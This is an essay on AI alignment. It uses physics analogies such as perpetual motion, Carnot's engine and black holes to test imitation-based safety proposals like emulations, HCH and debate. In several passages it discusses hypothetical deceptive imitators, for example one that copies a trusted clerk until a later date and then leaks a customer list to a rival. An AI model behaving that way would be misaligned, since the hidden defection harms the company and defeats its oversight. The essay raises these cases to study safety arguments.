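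The mistake is leaving out the recoil on whatever changes the speed of the masses. If a motor gives a mass five units of momentum to the right, the motor and the ship it is bolted to receive five units to the left. When people pointed this out, Mr L said he had added "compensators" to keep the forces from cancelling exactly. He had a spreadsheet that showed a net thrust, but he would not let anyone see it.

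Yudkowsky argues that one can know the spreadsheet is wrong without seeing it. Whenever two parts of the ship, i and j, push on each other,

Δpᵢ + Δpⱼ = 0

where Δp is the change in a part's momentum. The change for the whole ship is a sum of such terms, and a sum of zeros is zero no matter how many compensators there are. If Mr L had claimed to have found new physics, he could have let people watch a prototype hover. That would have been very unlikely to work, but it was at least conceivable. A calculation that starts with ordinary parts and ends with thrust must contain an error.

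The complexity of the design made such an error more likely to go uncorrected. Suppose Mr L tried 100 arrangements of compensators, and each calculation had a 2% chance of containing an error that made the arrangement appear to produce thrust. The chance that at least one arrangement seemed to work is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, and he would have kept that one.

Yudkowsky thinks many alignment schemes go wrong in the same way. He wants an inventor to begin with the idea that overcomes the main difficulty, and he loses hope if the inventor begins with the machinery. He applied this test to *debate*, a proposal in which AI systems argue and people judge who is right. At a recent conference, he asked Geoffrey Irving, a researcher who favours the method, what would happen if people tended to make the same mistakes. Judges who flipped coins would share no bias but would clearly be useless, so Yudkowsky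 asked what else judges need. Irving called it a good question and said he might need to get back to him.

The question matters for copies of Joan as well. Suppose 60% of people would misjudge a particular argument. If 101 of them vote independently, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time, so adding judges makes the result worse. Some of Yudkowsky's readers answered that debaters can look for the line of argument that helps the judges most, and that a counterexample is much easier to check than to find. This is a good answer for mathematics, but it is less convincing for questions where people share a prejudice that no simple check can correct.

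*Shell games* (tsvibt, 2022), an essay by the alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, describes a conversation with the inventor of a perpetual-motion wheel. Weights on hinged bars swing outward on the way down, where they turn the wheel harder, and inward on the way up. The questioner objects that swinging a weight up and over takes energy, so the inventor decides to slide the weights sideways instead, which takes almost none. But sliding them back in at the bottom means lifting them, so the inventor adds a ramp, which pushes back on the wheel. Each answer moves the required work to a part of the wheel that the two weren't discussing.

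Benson-Tilsen suggests asking where an alignment scheme's superhuman work happens, how the system comes to understand new things, what determines the direction in which it pushes the world, and how much depends on human judgement. The answers are consistent for an emulation of Joan: a fast Joan does the work, she learns by thinking, and her own wishes set the direction. It is harder to get consistent answers about HCH, the tree of copies who consult one another. Its defenders may say that it is safe because each copy does a small, harmless job, and that its ability comes from the tree as a whole, but they still have to explain why the whole tree is safe.

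Benson-Tilsen admits that a good idea might not have fixed answers, just as different beams in a sound building may carry the load depending on where people put the furniture. A reviewer of his essay added that a cute analogy by itself proves little, and that a particular proposal might not have the fault.

### Is there anything like a conservation law?

Physicists can reject Mr L's drive because they have overwhelming evidence for the law it breaks, but alignment has no such law. One of Yudkowsky's readers asked which law would show that every proposal must solve some hard part, and could think only of a loose argument about systems that pursue goals. Another observed that engineers often get adequate results by working around the hard part of a problem, but granted that this is a poor habit if the first failure kills everyone.

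Yudkowsky does not claim that alignment is impossible, and he accepts that a hard step may look easy once someone has solved it. He also warns that people can misuse his test. As an example, he imagines a prosecutor at the 1925 Scopes trial, where a teacher faced charges for teaching evolution, demanding to know which monkey gave birth to a non-monkey. No single birth did, because small changes can add up to a large one over many generations, although any number of zeros still adds up to zero. A critic should therefore have a reason to think that there must be a decisive step before asking for it.

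Human-imitating AI also differs from a perpetual-motion machine in that trustworthy minds already exist. Many people can be trusted with a customer list, for example, while nobody has ever seen a perpetual-motion machine. Physics therefore permits trustworthy minds, but this doesn't show that a company can train one from old letters.

Part of the imitation problem has something like a conservation law, and the critic's question is fair there. Ordinary mail never changes the odds between the true description of Joan and the hypothesis that copies her until some future day and then sends the list to a rival. The company can therefore reject, without studying the details, any plan to remove this danger by training on more ordinary mail.

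We can also use it to ask of any other plan which step deals with a hypothesis that the mail cannot rule out. In Cohen and colleagues' plan, it is the step where the cautious imitator asks Joan. In a plan to inspect the network's internal workings, it is the inspection, which would supply evidence that is not in the mail. Neither plan resembles Mr L's compensators, because each includes a step meant to deal with such a hypothesis.

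### Newton's cannonball

In *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a dialogue MIRI published on its website, Yudkowsky uses physics to defend work on ideal systems. He imagines a world where people can build rockets but don't understand gravity. One character, Beth, wants to know how a rocket could reach the moon. She suspects that the path isn't straight and that the rocket's nose may not need to point at the moon. Her group is studying how to fire a cannonball so that it keeps circling the Earth. Alfonso, who is talking to her, doesn't see what cannonballs have to do with reaching the moon.

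According to the University of Virginia's *Cannon on a Mountain*, Newton drew the same cannon on an imaginary mountain far above the atmosphere, so that he could ignore air resistance. A slow ball lands nearby, while a faster one travels so far that the direction of gravity changes noticeably during its flight. At a certain speed, the ball circles the Earth.

We can work out that speed from how things fall near the ground. A ball falls 4.9 metres in its first second. Over a distance d, the Earth's surface curves away from a straight line by about d²/2R, where R is the Earth's radius (6,400 kilometres). Over 7.9 kilometres, that is 4.9 metres. A ball travelling at 7.9 kilometres a second therefore falls as fast as the ground curves away, and never gets closer to it. As NASA explains, a spacecraft in orbit is doing basically the same thing. A rocket gives it a push, and it then falls for the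 rest of its working life, with a few adjustments from its thrusters.

Newton's cannonball showed people what an orbit is long before anyone could reach one, but not how to build a rocket. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* points out that Newton's mechanics helped people get to the moon but was not sufficient, and that researchers began studying spacecraft paths in detail only in the 1930s. A defender of Yudkowsky's dialogue noted that it only explains how he sees the state of alignment research, and gives no evidence that alignment is like rocketry in a world without Newton. Critics thought the dialogue favoured MIRI, because readers already know that Beth, who represents MIRI, is right.

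The product formula for Joan's correspondence is the closest analogue in imitation to Newton's cannonball. It is exact and very simple, and one can add what it leaves out, such as a small error rate, just as one can add air resistance to Newton's example. An imitator that asks Joan for help when it is unsure can also correct its course, much as a spacecraft does with thrusters.

But Newton's example relies on gravity acting on a fast ball in the same way as on a slow one, so we can use observations of falling stones to predict what happens at a speed nobody has tried. The product formula doesn't explain why Joan replies as she does, so her replies to ordinary letters don't determine her reply to the one about the bankruptcy. An emulation is more like the cannonball, because Joan's brain cells follow the same rules whichever letter she is reading. A program that had those rules right could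 be trusted with a letter unlike any before it. Researchers would still have to find the rules, and they would need a very accurate scan to apply them to Joan.

### Carnot's engine

In an 1824 book about steam engines, the French engineer Sadi Carnot asked how much work an engine can get from a given amount of heat, and whether another fluid, such as alcohol, would do better than steam. Norton (2022), in *How Analogy Helped Create the New Science of Thermodynamics*, explains how Carnot answered both questions by reasoning about an engine that nobody can build.

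Carnot's engine produces work by letting heat pass from a hot boiler to a cold condenser. It is *reversible*, meaning that the same amount of work can run it backwards and return the same heat to the boiler. Suppose it gets 30 units of work from 100 units of heat, and an inventor claims that a better design gets 35. Carnot could use 30 of those 35 units to run his own engine backwards, which would return all the heat to the boiler and leave five units of work over. He could repeat this forever, which is impossible. Therefore no engine working between the same two temperatures, whatever its fluid or design, can get more work from the same heat than the reversible one.

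Today, engineers write the limit as 1 − T₂/T₁, where T₁ and T₂ are the temperatures of the boiler and condenser in kelvins. With a boiler at 200°C and a condenser at 40°C, no engine can turn more than about 34% of its heat into work.

Carnot reached this result with a false theory. He believed that heat was caloric, a substance no engine could use up, so he thought an engine gets its work from the fall of caloric from a high temperature to a low one. He compared this with water falling on a wheel, where the most work the waterfall can yield depends on the amount of water and the height of the fall, not on the wheel. Norton calls the belief in caloric a "fortuitous error" because it drew Carnot's attention to the colder end of the engine. Somebody who knew that engines turn heat into work might have looked for an engine that turned all of its heat into work, which is impossible.

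Norton also traces Carnot's method to his father Lazare, who had studied the efficiency of ordinary machines. Lazare's basic process was the collision of hard bodies, in which motion disappears. This was a poor foundation for mechanics but a good model for heat engines, which also lose potential work whenever heat passes straight from a hot body to a cold one. Carnot extended Lazare's finding that machines work best without sudden shocks to heat engines, which work best without sudden drops in temperature. The analogy succeeded because both kinds of machine lose useful work when the forces driving them are out of balance, and this remained true after physicists gave up caloric.

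This story offers only limited comfort. Some readers of Norton's account suspect that Carnot was lucky, since many other people must have tried other bad analogies that led nowhere and were forgotten. Others reply that there are so many possible theories that Carnot could not have found the right one without good guidance. Whichever is right, later physicists kept Carnot's result because they could repair the proof, not because the comparison with a water wheel was attractive.

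Perfect imitation sets no limit of this kind on how safe or how capable an assistant can be. An assistant could give away the customer list less often than Joan does, for example by never answering letters. A chess program that copies several players and always picks their most popular move can beat all of them.

The information available to a predictor limits how accurate it can be. When a customer asks to pay late, a predictor that matches Joan's probability of 0.7 incurs an average logarithmic penalty of 0.61, and one that chooses 0.9 incurs about 0.76. No learning method can get below 0.61 with the same information, just as no choice of fluid can make an engine more efficient than Carnot's. More information can lower this limit. If Joan's answer depends entirely on the customer's payment record, a predictor that sees the record can avoid any penalty.

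This result is less useful to the photocopier company than Carnot's was to engineers. Engineers could find their limit with two thermometers, but the company can't find its limit directly because Joan answers each letter only once and nobody knows how much her answers vary. A low penalty also means only that the assistant is accurate on the letters that arrive, and an assistant can be very accurate on those and still do something terrible later.

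### Perfect copies and nearly perfect ones

Carnot's reversible engine is harder to make sense of than a frictionless pulley, because its description contradicts itself. Heat moves only when one body is warmer than another, but an engine that wastes nothing must never let heat pass between bodies at different temperatures. A reversible engine would therefore have to be changing and not changing at the same time. Norton resolves the contradiction by replacing the impossible process with a series of possible ones. Each has smaller temperature differences and takes longer than the one before, and their efficiencies approach Carnot's limit without reaching it. On this reading, a statement about the reversible engine describes the limit that real engines approach as their temperature differences shrink.

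A perfect imitator need not involve any contradiction, but the company will only ever have imperfect ones, so it needs to know whether they approach the perfect case in the ways that matter. *Approximation and Idealization* (Norton, 2012) distinguishes two ways of describing something inexactly. An *approximation* is an inexact description of the thing one is studying. An *idealisation* is a different thing, real or imaginary, some of whose properties inexactly describe the first. For example, it is an approximation to say that the speed of a stone early in its fall through thin air is gt, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. A stone falling in a vacuum, where the speed is exactly gt, is an idealisation.

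The molecules of an ideal gas take up no room and do not attract one another, and a real gas behaves more like an ideal one as it gets thinner. But Norton shows that a system's properties don't always approach those of its idealisation. As a ball with a radius of one is stretched lengthwise into a longer and longer egg shape, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. If the stretching went on for ever, the result would be an infinite cylinder, whose ratio is 2. The ratios differ because the egg shapes always narrow towards their ends and the cylinder doesn't. Someone who used the cylinder to estimate the surface area of a very long egg shape would get an answer about 15% too low.

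He also gives examples from physics. According to the equations for a row of weights joined by springs, a finite row at rest stays at rest, but an infinite row can start to move by itself, which violates conservation of energy. An infinite system can therefore be a bad guide to a very large finite one.

Imitators can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a company makes better and better assistants and gives each one as much work as its accuracy seems to justify. An assistant that errs once in a thousand replies writes a thousand, and one that errs once in a million writes a million. With an error rate of 1/n and n replies, the chance of at least one error is

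1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ

which approaches 63% as n grows. For a perfect imitator, the chance is zero. The assistants become as accurate as anyone could wish, but the company never gets closer to a year without a mistake. If it kept the amount of work fixed, the chance would fall to zero as it should. So the perfect case is a good guide for a fixed number of letters and a bad one if the company expands its use of the assistant as quickly as the assistant improves.

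Trees of copies are another example. When a prejudice misleads the copies at the bottom, adding levels makes the answers worse, yet an endless tree of the same copies has a consistent solution in which every copy is always right. Someone who studied only that solution would wrongly conclude that deep finite trees work perfectly.

The company could also end up with the wrong kind of imitator. Training on more ordinary mail may bring an assistant closer to imitating Joan's ordinary replies perfectly, but it might still answer the bankruptcy letter differently than she would. The simple safety argument applies only to a perfect imitator that would answer both as she would.

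### Machines that can ask anything

Computer scientists also use an impossible machine, the *Turing machine*, which has an endless tape to write on. This rarely misleads them, because real computers cannot do anything that a Turing machine cannot, and any calculation that a Turing machine finishes uses only a limited length of tape, so a real computer with enough memory could do it too.

When researchers treat HCH as a model of computation, they replace the human with a program and ask which problems the tree of copies can solve. Suppose a lock has forty on-off switches, and only one combination opens it. The program at the top asks one copy to try the combinations with the first switch on and another to try those with it off. Each copy divides its combinations by the second switch in the same way, and so on. After forty levels, about a trillion copies each have one combination to try. Each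 copy's task is simple, and together they search all the combinations in the time it takes to pass messages down forty levels and back.

This is a real result about what a tree can do, but its weakness is that one could prove it without knowing anything about people. The program passes on each message exactly, whereas Joan might misread one in a thousand. She and her copies would then make at least one mistake about 8% of the time along a single path of forty levels down and forty back. Unlike the program, Joan might also have an opinion about whether the lock should be opened. The company was interested in HCH because of her judgement, which no proof can include until somebody defines it.

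Computer science offers the clearest case in which it is fair to demand the decisive step of an argument. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve reasonably quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check reasonably quickly. Most experts believe that the two are different, but nobody has proved it. In 1975, Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay imagined giving every program access to an *oracle*, a box that answers certain questions in one step. They showed that P and NP become the same with some oracles and different with others. Many methods of proof would work equally well with any oracle, so they can't settle the question.

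Roughly, if the oracle can solve extremely hard problems at once, solving a problem becomes as easy as checking a solution. If the oracle instead recognises one secret password of fifty binary digits, a program can check a guess with a single question, but might need about 10¹⁵ questions to find the password.

Most simple methods of proof work equally well whether or not the programs have an oracle. Such a method can't show that P and NP differ, because it would also show that they differ with the oracle that makes them the same. A reader of *Cat-Belling Problems* therefore thought it reasonable to ask anyone with such a proof which step would fail if the programs had an oracle. But the reader said it would be unreasonable to ask which of the fourteen steps in a proof of Löb's theorem, a result in logic, overcomes the essential difficulty, because each step might be elementary and bring the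 conclusion a little closer.

An argument that imitation is safe can be tested in a similar way, by replacing Joan with a con artist. If every step still holds, the argument can't show that the assistant is safe, because a perfect copy of a con artist is not safe. The product formula and the 2022 theorem about the imitator that asks for help both hold for a con artist, and Mijic's proof holds for a world governed by crooks. These results show only that the copy is about as safe as the original, and most of the papers claim no more than that.

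Cohen and Hutter's argument about human extinction is different. It depends on the claim that very few people would let humanity die out, so it would fail, as it should, if the person imitated were one of those few. The question identifies the claim about people that they need to defend, though it doesn't show that their argument is right. The question is also useful for HCH. An argument that a tree of a billion Joans would give honest answers should have a step that would fail for a billion con artists.

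### Black holes and objects beyond experiment

Physicists also disagree about how far to trust an analogy when they can't do the experiment. In the early 1970s, Stephen Hawking proved that the area of a black hole's *event horizon*, the surface from which nothing can return, never decreases. This resembled the second law of thermodynamics, according to which entropy, a measure of disorder, never decreases. Jacob Bekenstein argued that the area really is a measure of the black hole's entropy. Hawking then calculated that black holes give off radiation at the temperature the analogy required. Many physicists now think black holes literally obey thermodynamics, and use this as their main clue to a quantum theory of gravity.

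In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Are We All Wrong About Black Holes?*, the philosopher Craig Callender explains why he is sceptical of the analogy. He suggests taking a textbook on thermodynamics, replacing its terms with their counterparts for black holes, and seeing which sentences are still true. In the textbook, two objects can be in equilibrium with each other, and this gives temperature its meaning. A black hole can be in a steady state, but not with another black hole. Nor can anyone cut a black hole in half and compare the halves, as one can with a hot brick.

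Callender also objects that the event horizon, unlike a box of gas, is not a local object, because its location depends on the whole of space and time, including what will fall in later. He also rejects Bekenstein's original reason for giving black holes an entropy, which was that when something falls in, its entropy vanishes and the black hole must make up for the loss. Callender answers that a steam engine beyond the horizon can still do as much work as before, even though nobody outside can know about it. These are serious objections to treating the two kinds of law as identical, but they are weaker against the more modest view that the resemblance is a good clue, particularly since Hawking's calculation gave the right temperature without being designed to.

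Callender notes that the laws of ordinary thermodynamics can be explained as descriptions of the most likely behaviour of huge numbers of particles. Physicists have not agreed on an explanation of this kind for black holes. In Norton's terms, they have a long list of similarities between black holes and thermodynamic systems, and are still looking for the fact that explains them.

In 1981, the physicist William Unruh pointed out that a fluid flowing faster than sound traps sound waves, much as a black hole traps light, and should give off a faint sound corresponding to the radiation Hawking predicted for black holes. Experimenters have since reported such an effect in laboratory models made of extremely cold gases. Some philosophers of science think these experiments can count as evidence about black holes if there are good reasons to believe that the effect does not depend on what the fluid,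 or space itself, is made of. Others reply that this belief is in doubt for black holes and that no experiment on a gas can settle it.

Experiments that test a cautious learner on a simulated clerk face the same objection. A failure would be informative, because a method that can't cope with a simple clerk is unlikely to cope with Joan. A success would support the method only to the extent that Joan resembles the simulated clerk in the relevant way, for example by being close to one of the learner's hypotheses. The company is in a better position than the physicists because it can check some of this with ordinary mail, but it can't check what Joan would do with power over everybody else.

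Callender's exercise with the textbook is also worth trying on people and their copies. If we take what the company knows about managing Joan and replace her name with that of her emulation, many of the sentences stay true. Both know the customers and dislike rudeness. But Joan goes home at six, can be in only one place, and would need years to learn what a fast copy could learn in a month. The company came to trust her under those conditions, and it should find out which of them its trust depends on before extending that trust to the copy.
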